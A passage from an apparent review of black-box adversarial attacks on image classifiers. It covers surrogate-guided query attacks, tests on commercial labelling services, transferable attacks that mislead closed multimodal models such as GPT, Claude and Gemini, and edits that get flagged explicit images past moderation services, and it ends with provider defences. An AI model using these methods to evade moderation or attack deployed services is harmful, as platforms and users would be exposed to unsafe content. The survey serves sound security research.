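Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on ImageNet classifiers whose defences alter the image before classifying it. The table gives the success rate within 10,000 queries, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. RGF is the attack with random patterns alone. The last column shows RGF with smooth patterns instead of a surrogate.

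| Defence | RGF | With a surrogate (P-RGF) | With smooth patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 41.5% (3,126) | 61.4% (2,419) | 70.4% (2,828) |
| Random changes to the input | 19.5% (3,259) | 60.4% (2,153) | 54.9% (2,819) |
| Noise-removing network | 50.3% (3,569) | 51.4% (2,858) | 83.7% (2,230) |

Knowing only that photographs are smooth helped more than the surrogate did in two of the three cases, even though the surrogate was trained on the same data as the target. An attacker who already uses smoothness also gains less from a surrogate. In the earlier example with tiles of 4 by 4 pixels and β = 0.6, each random pattern was as useful as nearly six ordinary ones. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 would replace only about 260 of these patterns, compared with 1,500 ordinary ones. Smoothness and a surrogate still complement each other, and Cheng and colleagues got their best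 results on undefended classifiers by using both.

### Directions that don't depend on the target's classes

P-RGF takes the gradient of an attack objective on the surrogate, so the surrogate needs the picture's class or a related one. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, removed this requirement with output diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the surrogate's classes, adds up the class scores with these weights, and uses the gradient of the sum as a search direction:

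v = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖

New weights give a new direction. Each direction changes the surrogate's scores strongly, whereas a random pixel pattern hardly affects them. The directions from one surrogate also lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as it has classes, which is 1,000 for an ImageNet model, compared with 150,528 for the full pixel space. The surrogate's classes can differ from the target's, as long as the same changes to the image also affect the target's scores.

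In a test with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the target's scores spread out about ten times as far for images altered with ODS as for images altered with random noise. Networks with random weights produced no such spread, so the benefit comes from what the surrogate learned in training.

Tashiro and colleagues compared ODS with P-RGF in attacks on ResNet-50, with ResNet-34 as the only surrogate. In targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, random patterns succeeded on 25.0% of images, P-RGF on 65.3% and ODS on 92.0%. In untargeted attacks with an ℓ2 limit, all three always succeeded, but random patterns needed an average of 633 queries, P-RGF 211 and ODS 133. These reductions are large, but smaller than the formula might suggest. The attacks used only ten patterns per estimate, so a direction with an alignment of 0.1 would make each estimate as good as one made with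 about 150 times as many queries. The researchers don't report the surrogate's alignment, but repeated errors of the kind described above could account for some of the shortfall.

Surrogates did not help where random search was already fast. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, Square Attack averaged 60 queries without a surrogate, while ODS with four surrogates averaged 78. In targeted attacks, however, ODS averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,317.

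Suya and colleagues ran the same targeted test on their attack, Hybrid-Square, whose warm start cut Square Attack's average to 117 queries. Hybrid-Square runs Square Attack only on images whose adversarial examples don't transfer from the four surrogates. It succeeded on every image, while ODS succeeded on 97.7%. If the remaining images each took as many queries as Square Attack's average without the warm start, only about 5% of the images can have needed Square Attack.

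The result depends on surrogates that transfer almost perfectly, and those surrogates had the same training data and classes as the target. If only 24% of images transferred, the same arithmetic would give an average of about 1,760 queries, a reduction of a quarter. A mismatched surrogate is therefore much more useful if its failed attempts also leave the image closer to the desired class.

### A warm start from a proxy class

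Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with surrogates and targets that had no classes in common. They pushed the image towards a proxy class on the surrogates for ten steps, then used RGF until the attack succeeded or reached 5,000 queries. In one test, the target class was "mustelids", the family of weasels and otters, and the proxy was "monkey". The table shows targeted success, averaged over six target architectures.

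| Start | No queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| TMIM, attack on the surrogates' output | 9% | 31% | 55% |
| FDA, attack on intermediate layers | 24% | 61% | 81% |

The FDA start fooled the classifier on 24% of the images without any queries. If attacks on the other 76% had then succeeded at the rate for original images, the total after 500 queries would have been 33%. The actual total was 61%, so the surrogate must have brought many of the remaining images closer to the target class. This result is more encouraging for an attacker with unsuitable data because a monkey is not an obvious substitute for a weasel.

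Inkawhich and colleagues ran the test for four pairs of classes, and the FDA start reached about 80% or more after 1,000 queries for every pair. But as in their transfer tests, the classes in each pair corresponded strongly and the targets had only 15 classes. The query counts also exclude those needed to find the proxy classes. Since RGF needs scores, the results don't apply directly to a service that returns only labels.

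### Using a surrogate when the target returns only labels

In a ray attack, the attacker wants to know how the distance to the target's decision boundary changes when the search direction θ tilts. A surrogate can suggest a good tilt. Ma and colleagues obtain it without sending a query:

1. Follow θ from the original image and use binary search on the surrogate to find the distance at which its label changes.
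2. Hold that distance fixed and compute how the surrogate's lead at this point changes as θ tilts.
3. Use the resulting gradient as the surrogate direction p.

Changing θ in a way that raises the lead at the boundary also moves the boundary further away, so this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's own distance. In a targeted attack, θ may reach the desired class in the target model but a different class in the surrogate. The attack then has to aim at another class on the surrogate, much as Inkawhich and colleagues aim at a proxy class.

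Prior-Sign-OPT adds p to Sign-OPT's list of random patterns and treats it like the rest. It sends one query and counts the direction as +1 or −1. This wastes most of what a good surrogate offers, because p gets the same weight as each of the 199 random patterns. The expected cosine for one surrogate is about

[α + (q − 1)·√(1 − α²)·√(2/(πd))] / √q

For q = 200 and a 224 by 224 image, an alignment of 0.1 raises the cosine only from 0.029 to 0.036. Even a perfect surrogate would raise it only to 1/√200, or 0.071. The sign rule can also make a well-aligned surrogate harmful. Ma and colleagues calculate that, for 32 by 32 images, an alignment above about 0.61 makes the estimate worse than using no surrogate.

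Prior-OPT, their other attack, gives the surrogate direction its proper weight. It adds up the random patterns by sign, as Sign-OPT does, and scales the sum to a single direction of length one. It then measures the actual change in distance along this direction and along p, using a binary search for each, and weights the two by the results. The squared cosine becomes roughly

α² + (1 − α²) · 2q/(πd)

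The table compares the expected cosines for q = 200 and d = 150,528.

| Alignment α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.501 |

If each binary search takes 20 queries, a Prior-OPT estimate takes 239 queries instead of 200. With an alignment α of 0.1, it is as accurate as a Sign-OPT estimate that uses about 2,560 queries. But the extra searches reduce the total number of queries only when α exceeds about 0.013, five times the threshold for score access. A weak surrogate may therefore save queries on a service that returns scores but increase them on one that doesn't.

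### Results with good and poor surrogates

Ma and colleagues tested both attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using surrogates trained on the same data. The surrogate's architecture made a large difference. Against ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the average ℓ2 change after 2,000 untargeted queries from 21.2 with Sign-OPT to 7.1 with Prior-OPT. Against a Swin transformer, the same surrogate reduced it only from 53.4 to 39.4, and after 10,000 queries the benefit had almost disappeared (9.9 with Sign-OPT, 9.6 with Prior-OPT). Adding four more surrogates, all with transformer components, reduced the 10,000-query figure for Swin to 2.6.

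A poor surrogate can also make an attack worse. When the target was another transformer, ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as its surrogate was ahead of Sign-OPT after 1,000 untargeted queries but behind after 10,000, with an average change of 5.2 compared with Sign-OPT's 4.6. The gap was wider in targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, where Prior-OPT averaged 11.1 and Sign-OPT 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT reached 8.0 in that test, since it uses only one query on the surrogate in each estimate. Ma and colleagues attribute Prior-OPT's weakness in targeted attacks to the number of queries its binary searches need when α is small. Another possible cause is that the surrogate repeats the same error at every step, which would fit the early gain followed by a loss.

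They also removed the random patterns, so that the attack could move only in directions derived from the surrogates. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, this version of Prior-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 12.5% of images after 2,000 queries and 12.7% after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which has no surrogate, rose from 1.9% to 61.2% over the same range. Surrogates speed up the early part of an attack, but once their directions are exhausted, further progress requires random patterns.

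A warm start speeds up label-only attacks as well. Starting Prior-OPT from an adversarial example made on the surrogate raised its untargeted success rate against ResNet-101 from 42.0% to 94.6% at 1,000 queries. With 10,000 queries, both versions succeeded on more than 99% of images.

An attack on CLIP is the closest these experiments come to mismatched training data. The target was a large version of CLIP that chose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, and the surrogates were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The table shows the share of images on which untargeted attacks succeeded, with an ℓ2 perturbation limit of 12.3.

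| Surrogates | Prior-Sign-OPT, 2,000 queries | Prior-Sign-OPT, 10,000 queries | Prior-OPT, 2,000 queries | Prior-OPT, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sign-OPT) | 15.2% | 19.4% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.5% | 27.3% | 34.9% | 51.4% |
| ConViT | 16.3% | 31.5% | 43.3% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 17.6% | 37.4% | 50.1% | 73.4% |
| Five classifiers | 24.1% | 59.3% | 63.0% | 89.8% |

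Prior-OPT with one ImageNet surrogate achieved more in 2,000 queries than Sign-OPT did in 10,000. Prior-Sign-OPT was far less effective with the same surrogates, which confirms that the weighting matters in practice. CLIP was trained on different images and with a different method than the surrogates, so an attacker can benefit from a surrogate without copying how the target was trained.

However, the surrogates and the target in this test shared a list of classes. The web pictures CLIP was trained on also cover the everyday things in ImageNet, and Ma and colleagues kept only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly. The mismatch was therefore milder than it would be for an attacker using ImageNet to fool a classifier of medical scans.

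### Surrogates trained on 100 other classes

Tashiro and colleagues tested a larger mismatch. They trained five ResNet-18 surrogates on only 100 ImageNet classes, none of which included the images under attack. They then used ODS to choose the steps in Boundary Attack, which are otherwise random. The target was a ResNet-50 that returned only labels. The table gives the median ℓ2 change, so smaller numbers are better for the attacker.

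| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.86 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 18.25 |
| With ODS, 100 other classes | 11.27 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |
| With ODS, all ImageNet classes | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |

After 10,000 queries, the mismatched surrogates provided 89% of the ImageNet surrogates' improvement over Boundary Attack in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones. In untargeted attacks, their median change after 5,000 queries was 1.63, lower than HopSkipJump's after 10,000. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the missing classes, because the ImageNet surrogates had four different architectures, while the five mismatched ones shared a single architecture.

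Tashiro and colleagues call the surrogates' images out-of-distribution relative to the pictures under attack. The target was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so its training set included the 100 classes too. In the categories of the survey by Suya and colleagues, the attacker had label-only access and plentiful data that partly overlapped with the target's. The survey's grid lists no work with that combination. It also lists none with plentiful mismatched data and full scores, the category for the query test by Inkawhich and colleagues. Both experiments predate the survey, but each is only a short part of a paper that the survey would classify by its main attack.

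Mismatched surrogates cut a large share of the queries in both experiments, even though one used scores and a surrogate only at the start, while the other used labels and surrogates at every step. Both experiments drew all their images from ImageNet, so neither shows whether the reduction holds when the source and style of the pictures differ as well as the classes.

### Priors from image generators

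An attacker can also use a generator to narrow the search. CGAttack trains a generator on surrogates to learn which changes to a given picture tend to fool a classifier, then adjusts part of the generator using the target's outputs. MCGAttack trains across several surrogates so that the generator adapts to a new target more quickly.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested both methods with access to full scores and a limit of 100 queries per picture. MCGAttack succeeded on 82.6% of pictures against ResNet-50, and its successes took an average of four queries. Against five newer architectures, its success rate ranged from 20.9% to 49.4%. What the generator learned from its surrogates evidently worked much better against some targets than others.

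Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) needs no surrogate. It uses two publicly available models: a language model that can read images and an editor that changes a picture according to written instructions.

1. The language model proposes three realistic edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to materials or colours.
2. The editor makes each version, and the attacker sends it to the target.
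3. The attacker compares how far each edit lowered the lead of the correct class, and tries combining the best edit with the others.
4. The language model uses the results to propose new edits.
5. When the target gives a wrong label, the language model checks that the picture still looks natural and shows the same object. If not, the search continues.

ASA succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of pictures across eight ImageNet classifiers, and successful attacks took an average of 6 to 14 queries. The two highest success rates were against classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which suggests that this training offers little protection against kinds of changes it did not cover.

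These figures aren't comparable with those for Prior-OPT or Square Attack, because ASA has no perturbation limit. It can replace the whole background, which a person comparing the two pictures would notice at once. It is also hard to know how many of the target's errors were reasonable, because a language model rather than a person judged whether the object was still recognizable.

Like the attacks that use CLIP or Stable Diffusion, ASA relies on models that other people trained. Its edits to weather, background and materials suit everyday pictures. Weather edits don't apply to a chest X-ray, and changing its background or materials could destroy the content a doctor uses to read it.

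The attacker may not need queries for every picture. Song and colleagues took editing instructions that had worked on one picture and applied them to 50 other pictures of the same class. Eleven classifiers mislabeled an average of 42% to 44% of the edited pictures, depending on which classifier the attacker had queried. They mislabeled 27% to 31% when the instructions came from a version of the attack without its guided search. Both ranges appear to include pictures that the classifiers would have mislabeled without any edit, so the difference of 12 to 15 points is a better measure of what the queries contributed.

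## Tests on commercial image services

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers knew the training images and classes of the classifier they attacked. This was true even of the company-hosted classifiers in Papernot and colleagues' digit experiments, which were trained on images the researchers uploaded. A commercial labelling service has already been trained on images that only the company has seen. Tests on such services are therefore closer to a real attack, but their results are harder to interpret.

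### What a service returns

An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 known classes and gives them confidences that add up to one. Each test picture has one correct answer. Labelling services work differently. Baidu's recognizes more than 100,000 categories, according to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025). When Ilyas and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision in 2018, they could not find a complete list of its labels. The service returned a varying number of labels per picture, and their scores did not add up to one.

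An image can also have several correct labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Amazon labelled a photograph of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. For a handwritten zero, Amazon returned "text", "number" and "symbol", but not the digit. A test that accepted only the expected class as the top label would count both answers as errors before any attack, although none of the labels is wrong.

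The training data can change as well. Amazon says it has access to billions of images a day and keeps learning from new data, so someone who repeats a test a year later may be testing a different model without knowing it. The training images for an attacker's ImageNet surrogate probably overlap partly with those for a general labelling service, since both cover everyday things, but nobody outside the company can check how much.

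### Deciding whether an attack worked

Mao and colleagues had to match ten ImageNet classes to the labels each service used. For each class, they looked at the labels the service returned for unaltered pictures and picked out by hand every one that fitted. A class called "weapon", for example, might correspond to "gun" and "knife".

They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which they set to remove as many doubtful labels as possible without greatly reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures. The threshold was 50% for Amazon and Google, and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service), which give many of their labels low scores.

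Let M_c be the set of accepted labels for class c, and σ the threshold. An answer matches class c if it contains at least one label from M_c with a score above σ. Mao and colleagues then measure two things:

- The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial examples whose answer does not match the original class.
- The matching rate is the share whose answer matches the wrong class that the surrogate predicted.

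A single answer can count towards both rates, only one or neither. If a service returns "baseball" and "ambulance" for an altered picture of a baseball, the attack may have matched its target class without causing a misclassification. If the service returns only "sphere", the picture may count as misclassified even though the label is correct.

The choice of accepted labels can decide the result. Suppose an attack lowers "baseball" from 79% to 45% and leaves "sports" at 90%. The attack has failed if "sports" is an accepted label for baseballs, and succeeded if it isn't. Mao and colleagues accepted some broad labels like this, which makes the misclassification rate too low and the matching rate too high. But the threshold can also make the misclassification rate too high, because a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a success even if no wrong label appears. Both rates also include every adversarial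 example sent, even those made from pictures that the service had failed to recognize before the attack.

### Four services and 180 settings

Mao and colleagues combined different surrogate models and attack methods into 180 settings. They applied each setting to 200 pictures for each of two tasks, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples for object recognition and 36,000 for classifying faces as male or female.

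The surrogates for object recognition learned ten ImageNet classes from about 4,000 pictures. Most were ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining on all of ImageNet. The nine attack methods had a perturbation limit of 0.1, more than three times 8/255. At this limit a person can notice faint noise. Mao and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test.

The table shows the results for object recognition. The averages cover the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

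| Service | Average misclassification | Average matching | Misclassification with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

On Aliyun, more pictures received the surrogate's wrong class than lost their correct one. The service must therefore have returned both classes for at least a third of the pictures that received the wrong one. These pictures count as successes only if the attacker wants to add a false label rather than remove the true one.

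In the face test, average error rates ranged from 3% to 12% on the three services that offered this function. Google did not.

### What the averages hide

An average over settings is the expected result for someone who picks a surrogate and an attack method at random. Mao and colleagues compare this person to an inexperienced attacker. They used regression to estimate how much each choice mattered, since a better choice can do much more damage.

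Single-step attacks did best. With ResNet surrogates, the single-step fast gradient sign method caused about 7 percentage points more misclassification than its iterated version. Three methods that search for the smallest change that fools the surrogate did about 5 points worse than the iterated version.

The surrogate's architecture also mattered. In a separate regression with VGG surrogates, the estimated effects of the service, the attack and the network add up to about 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon for a single-step attack with VGG-16. These estimates assume that the effects are additive, but they show that Amazon's average of 7% is a poor guide to how well the best available attack works. However, an attacker who gets no feedback can't know in advance which setting will work best.

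Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the services by these results. The test covered only ten classes and used hand-made label lists and different thresholds.

Mao and colleagues also tested random noise, moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per picture until one fooled the surrogate, then sent the result to the services. On every service, this caused more errors than the average attack. It also did better than the fast gradient sign method with ResNet surrogates (about 30% on Google by the same kind of estimate), although both methods change each pixel value by 0.1.

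Mao and colleagues conclude that the ℓ2 norm of a change matters more than its ℓ∞ norm. Across their settings, misclassification correlated with the ℓ2 norm at more than 0.8 and with the ℓ∞ norm at no more than 0.41. This may explain why single-step attacks did well, since they change every pixel value as far as the limit allows.

Some of the attacks' success at such a generous limit probably came from plain noise rather than from what the surrogate had learned. The noise test doesn't show how much, because the surrogate helped to select the patterns, and the pictures for which it found a pattern may have been unusually easy to misclassify. Noise chosen without a surrogate would have been a better control.

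### Did better-trained surrogates help?

Pretraining the surrogates on ImageNet raised their accuracy by roughly 5%. In the object test, it lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points but raised the matching rate by 2.0 points. In the face test, it raised both rates, by 1.3 and 1.9 points.

Mao and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps more with simple tasks. The difference between the tasks could also come from their training method, because they retrained only the last layer of each pretrained network for objects but the whole network for faces.

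These effects were small. In the object test, the choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in misclassification, and the attack method for another 24%. Pretraining and two ways of enriching the surrogate's training pictures together accounted for about 1%. The attacker's data may still matter more than this suggests. Every object surrogate was trained or fine-tuned on the same ten classes, so the experiment never compared images that resembled the services' training data with images that didn't.

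### A targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack, from 2017, on the labelling service Clarifai. It relied on transfer from several ImageNet surrogates, without queries, and only 18% of its targeted adversarial examples worked.

One attack on Google's image service queried the service directly, without a surrogate model. The attack was designed for services that return only the top few scores. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, it made Google's service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", a label the service had not returned for the original photograph. The attackers needed no training images or list of Google's labels. They needed only a starting photograph that the service already labeled as a dog.

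Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated the Google attack on a single picture, so they give no success rate, and they do not report how many queries it took. The nearest figure is the median of 49,624 queries from their laboratory test of the same method, at a limit of 0.05. At the price Guo and colleagues gave for Google's service, that many queries would cost about $74. The Google attack may have needed fewer queries because its limit was looser, or more because the service has a larger set of labels and returns unexplained scores.

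Some products show labels without scores, as Google Photos did at the time. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the scores in the laboratory, the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, which would cost about $4,000 at the same price per query. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, but their developers measured this on laboratory models.

### Labelling services in recent papers

Papers on new attacks often include a small test on a commercial service. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tested Baidu's service with 60 pictures, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. It measured success in two ways, first by whether the top label was wrong and then by whether the correct label was missing from the top five. On both measures, the new attack beat its competitors by at least 5 percentage points, which is three pictures out of 60.

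*DP-TRAE* (2025) combined a surrogate with a limited number of queries and misled Baidu's service on 46 of 50 pictures (92%), judged by the top three labels. Many of the pictures fooled the service before the attack had used all its queries. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 97%. The result suggests that a hybrid attack can work well on a real service, but it can't be compared directly with Mao and colleagues' 19% because the two studies define success differently.

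Targeted attacks can also transfer to Google's service. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows several examples, including an altered picture that Google labelled "American lobster" with a score of 0.89. These are selected illustrations, so they don't indicate how often the attack works.

Image search is harder to score because a search service returns similar pictures instead of a class. Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder, their attack with CLIP as its surrogate, on search services from Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and devised new measures of success because the results varied so much. In one case study with a perturbation limit of 16/255, all the attacks they compared fooled an ImageNet classifier, but only UnivIntruder fooled every commercial system. An attack that transfers between ImageNet models may therefore fail on a commercial service, but one case study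 is not enough to estimate how often.

### Closed multimodal models as classifiers

A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text and answers in words. Users can ask it what a picture shows, which makes it a classifier without a fixed list of classes. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights and training data of their main models private.

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested five closed models from these three companies in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. They made untargeted adversarial examples using three ImageNet classifiers together, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and measured how often the closed models still classified the pictures correctly.

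| Pictures | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro | Claude Sonnet | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.1% | 85.6% | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| Momentum attack | 77.0% | 81.8% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| PGN, best earlier attack | 56.2% | 69.6% | 45.1% | 56.8% |
| Niu and colleagues' attack | 43.1% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 47.5% |

The new attack changed at least 40% of the answers that had been correct. This is good evidence that surrogates trained on ImageNet can mislead models with much broader training, at least on pictures of the kinds of things in ImageNet.

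The older momentum attack hardly affected the closed models. In Niu and colleagues' laboratory tests, the same attack fooled another ImageNet network on 55% of pictures, using only a ResNet-50 to craft them. Someone who tried only this attack might have concluded that closed models were safe.

Niu and colleagues' attack takes ten steps, each based on 20 gradients from points near the current image. Its success qualifies Mao and colleagues' finding that single-step attacks work better than iterative ones, because Mao and colleagues tested only simple iterative methods, which lack the newer measures against overfitting.

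### Attacks on captions

When a model describes a picture in words, researchers no longer have to match labels, but it is harder to tell whether an attack worked. Two correct captions can share hardly any words, and a caption can be partly wrong, so researchers usually use another model to judge the result.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, count a classification attack as successful if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For captioning, they use a judge model to assess success. Their untargeted attack used three versions of CLIP as surrogates and did not use the target's answers to refine the changes. It succeeded on 80.0% of pictures against GPT-4o, 66.8% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% against the much newer GPT-5.4.

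The stated limit on pixel changes was 8/255, but the attack applies this limit to the average change over the picture. It allows larger changes in the regions that matter most for the caption and smaller ones elsewhere. The success rates are therefore not strictly comparable with those of attacks that change no pixel value by more than 8/255.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues tested the harder, targeted version in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). They altered one picture in each of 1,000 pairs, by at most 16/255, to make a model describe it like the other. The target model captioned both pictures, and GPT-4o rated how similar the captions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

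| Target model | Three CLIP surrogates | One CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 14% |

These rates depend on the cut-off of 0.5. The average rating for GPT-5.4 was only 0.41, so the attack often failed to produce the intended description. Letting the models reason before answering changed the success rates by less than three percentage points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't repair an error the model made when it first processed the picture.

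Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by at least two thirds for every model. The three surrogates differed in size and architecture, and at least one was trained on LAION-2B. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra surrogates helped because of their architectures or the additional training data.

An attacker who targets captions needs no list of classes, because the second picture defines the goal. However, success is defined more loosely than in a targeted attack on a classifier, where the model has to return one particular label. A 44.5% success rate for captions therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 would return a given wrong class 44.5% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released models that these studies did not cover.

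### Moderation services

Websites use moderation services to decide whether an uploaded picture is acceptable. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested the services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier experiments with pictures from Bing and Google.

They avoided the problem of matching labels by using each service's own verdict as the reference. They kept only the pictures that a service flagged as unsafe in their original form, then measured how many it accepted after an edit:

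success rate = pictures flagged before the edit and accepted after it / pictures flagged before the edit

Amazon's and Google's services don't return a simple yes or no, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a flag. They counted any moderation label from Amazon, but counted a Google result only if it rated at least one category "likely" or higher. These definitions may partly explain differences between the two services' results.

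The comparison used 1,000 sexually explicit pictures, and the services flagged between 91% and 98.5% of them unedited. The researchers then applied seven simple edits that required no surrogate, training images or knowledge of the service. Three had a fixed strength and succeeded at rates from 0.8% to 44%, depending on the edit and the service. The other four had an adjustable strength, so the researchers limited them by setting a minimum structural similarity score, where 1 means two pictures are identical. With a minimum of 0.6, one of these edits succeeded on 46% of flagged pictures at Amazon, 32% at Google and 30% at OpenAI.

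Most of these edits are easy to see, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Someone who wants to get a picture past a moderation service may not mind, as long as people can still recognize what it shows. The measure also leaves out unsafe pictures that a service missed before they were edited, so it describes how stable the service's verdicts are rather than how much unsafe material gets through.

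The rates also depend heavily on the pictures. The three fixed edits changed 1% to 8% of OpenAI's verdicts on the explicit pictures, 16% to 35% on a broader collection of violent, sexual and self-harm images, and 14% to 21% on a collection of memes.

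## What providers can withhold, limit or detect

A provider can't stop customers from uploading altered pictures, but it controls what the service returns, what it charges per query, which queries it refuses, how it trains the model and how much it reveals about the training data. Each of these controls makes some attacks harder and has little effect on others.

### Returning less

The strictest option is to return only the predicted class. Score attacks then stop working, and an attacker who switches to a label-only attack usually needs far more queries. Model extraction also takes more queries but remains possible, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found with models much simpler than modern image classifiers. The restriction does not affect an attacker who works entirely on a downloaded surrogate.

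Many customers need confidence scores, for example to pass doubtful images to a human reviewer, so a provider may round the scores instead of withholding them. If a service rounds to two decimal places, a trial change to the image that shifts a score by 0.001 usually leaves the returned score the same, so attackers who estimate gradients from tiny changes learn little. Rounding should be less effective against attacks that make larger changes, such as Square Attack.

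Rounding also does little against attackers who need only broad patterns in the scores. *FaceLeaks* (2020) tested attacks that use a face recognition system's answers to infer private information about the data used to build it. Depending on the system, the attacks ranked a true case above a false one 62% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rounding the scores to one significant figure did not change these rates.

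A provider can also add random noise to the scores, but an attacker can send the same picture several times and average the results. Averaging k scores divides the noise by √k. If the noise is ten times as large as the change the attacker wants to measure, 100 repeats reduce it to the same size. Noise therefore increases the number of queries a score attack needs but does not prevent the attack. It can also change the predicted class. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that noise on the raw scores lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 1.7%.

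*Random Logit Scaling* avoids this problem by multiplying all the raw scores by the same random number, which never changes their order. But it distorts the confidences, which is a problem for customers who rely on them. If a two-class model scores one class 1 point above the other, its confidence in that class is 73%. Multiplying the scores by 0.5 lowers this to 62%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to more than 99.9%. Both factors are within the range used in tests of the defence.

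### Returning misleading scores

Some newer defences alter the scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* divides the range of the top class's lead over the runner-up into intervals of length τ. Within each interval, the reported lead switches many times between two lines. On the upper line it rises with the true lead, and on the lower line it falls as the true lead rises. An attacker who keeps every change that lowers the reported lead soon lands on the lower line, where reducing the true lead raises the reported one.

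The paper includes a proof for a randomized version. Suppose that the true lead starts at τ or more, that no single step changes it by more than s, and that the defence picks the upper line with probability p. An ordinary score attack then succeeds with a probability of at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

even with unlimited queries. With p = ½, τ = 6 and s = 0.5, this is 1 in 2,048. In the experiments, however, 28% of attacks succeeded against one classifier, so real images and attacks must often violate the assumptions.

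The table shows that classifier's accuracy under Square Attack, with 2,500 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.05. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across four versions of the attack, three of which sometimes accept changes that appear to weaken the attack. AAA is an earlier defence that misreports the lead along a continuous line or curve.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most damaging version |
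|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Noise added to the picture | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, straight lines | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine curve | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% offers limited reassurance, because the version of the attack that worked best against Dashed Line Defense is weak. It left even the undefended classifier with 58.1% accuracy. A better adaptive attack might do much more damage.

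Gradient confusion keeps the predicted class but uses the model's own gradients to alter the confidence scores, so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries, this reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while adding noise to the scores reduced it to 64.1%. On ImageNet, the defence moved an average of 29 percentage points of confidence from some classes to others, so customers would get badly distorted scores.

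Defences that leave the predicted class unchanged have no effect on label-only attacks, so they protect a service no better than returning only labels would. Gradient confusion limited Square Attack to a 33.8% success rate on an ImageNet transformer within 1,000 queries. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, RayS, which uses only labels, succeeded on 67.6% of images with the same number of queries and a tighter perturbation limit. RayS was tested on a different network, but an attacker who receives distorted scores may well do better to ignore them.

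### Charging for queries

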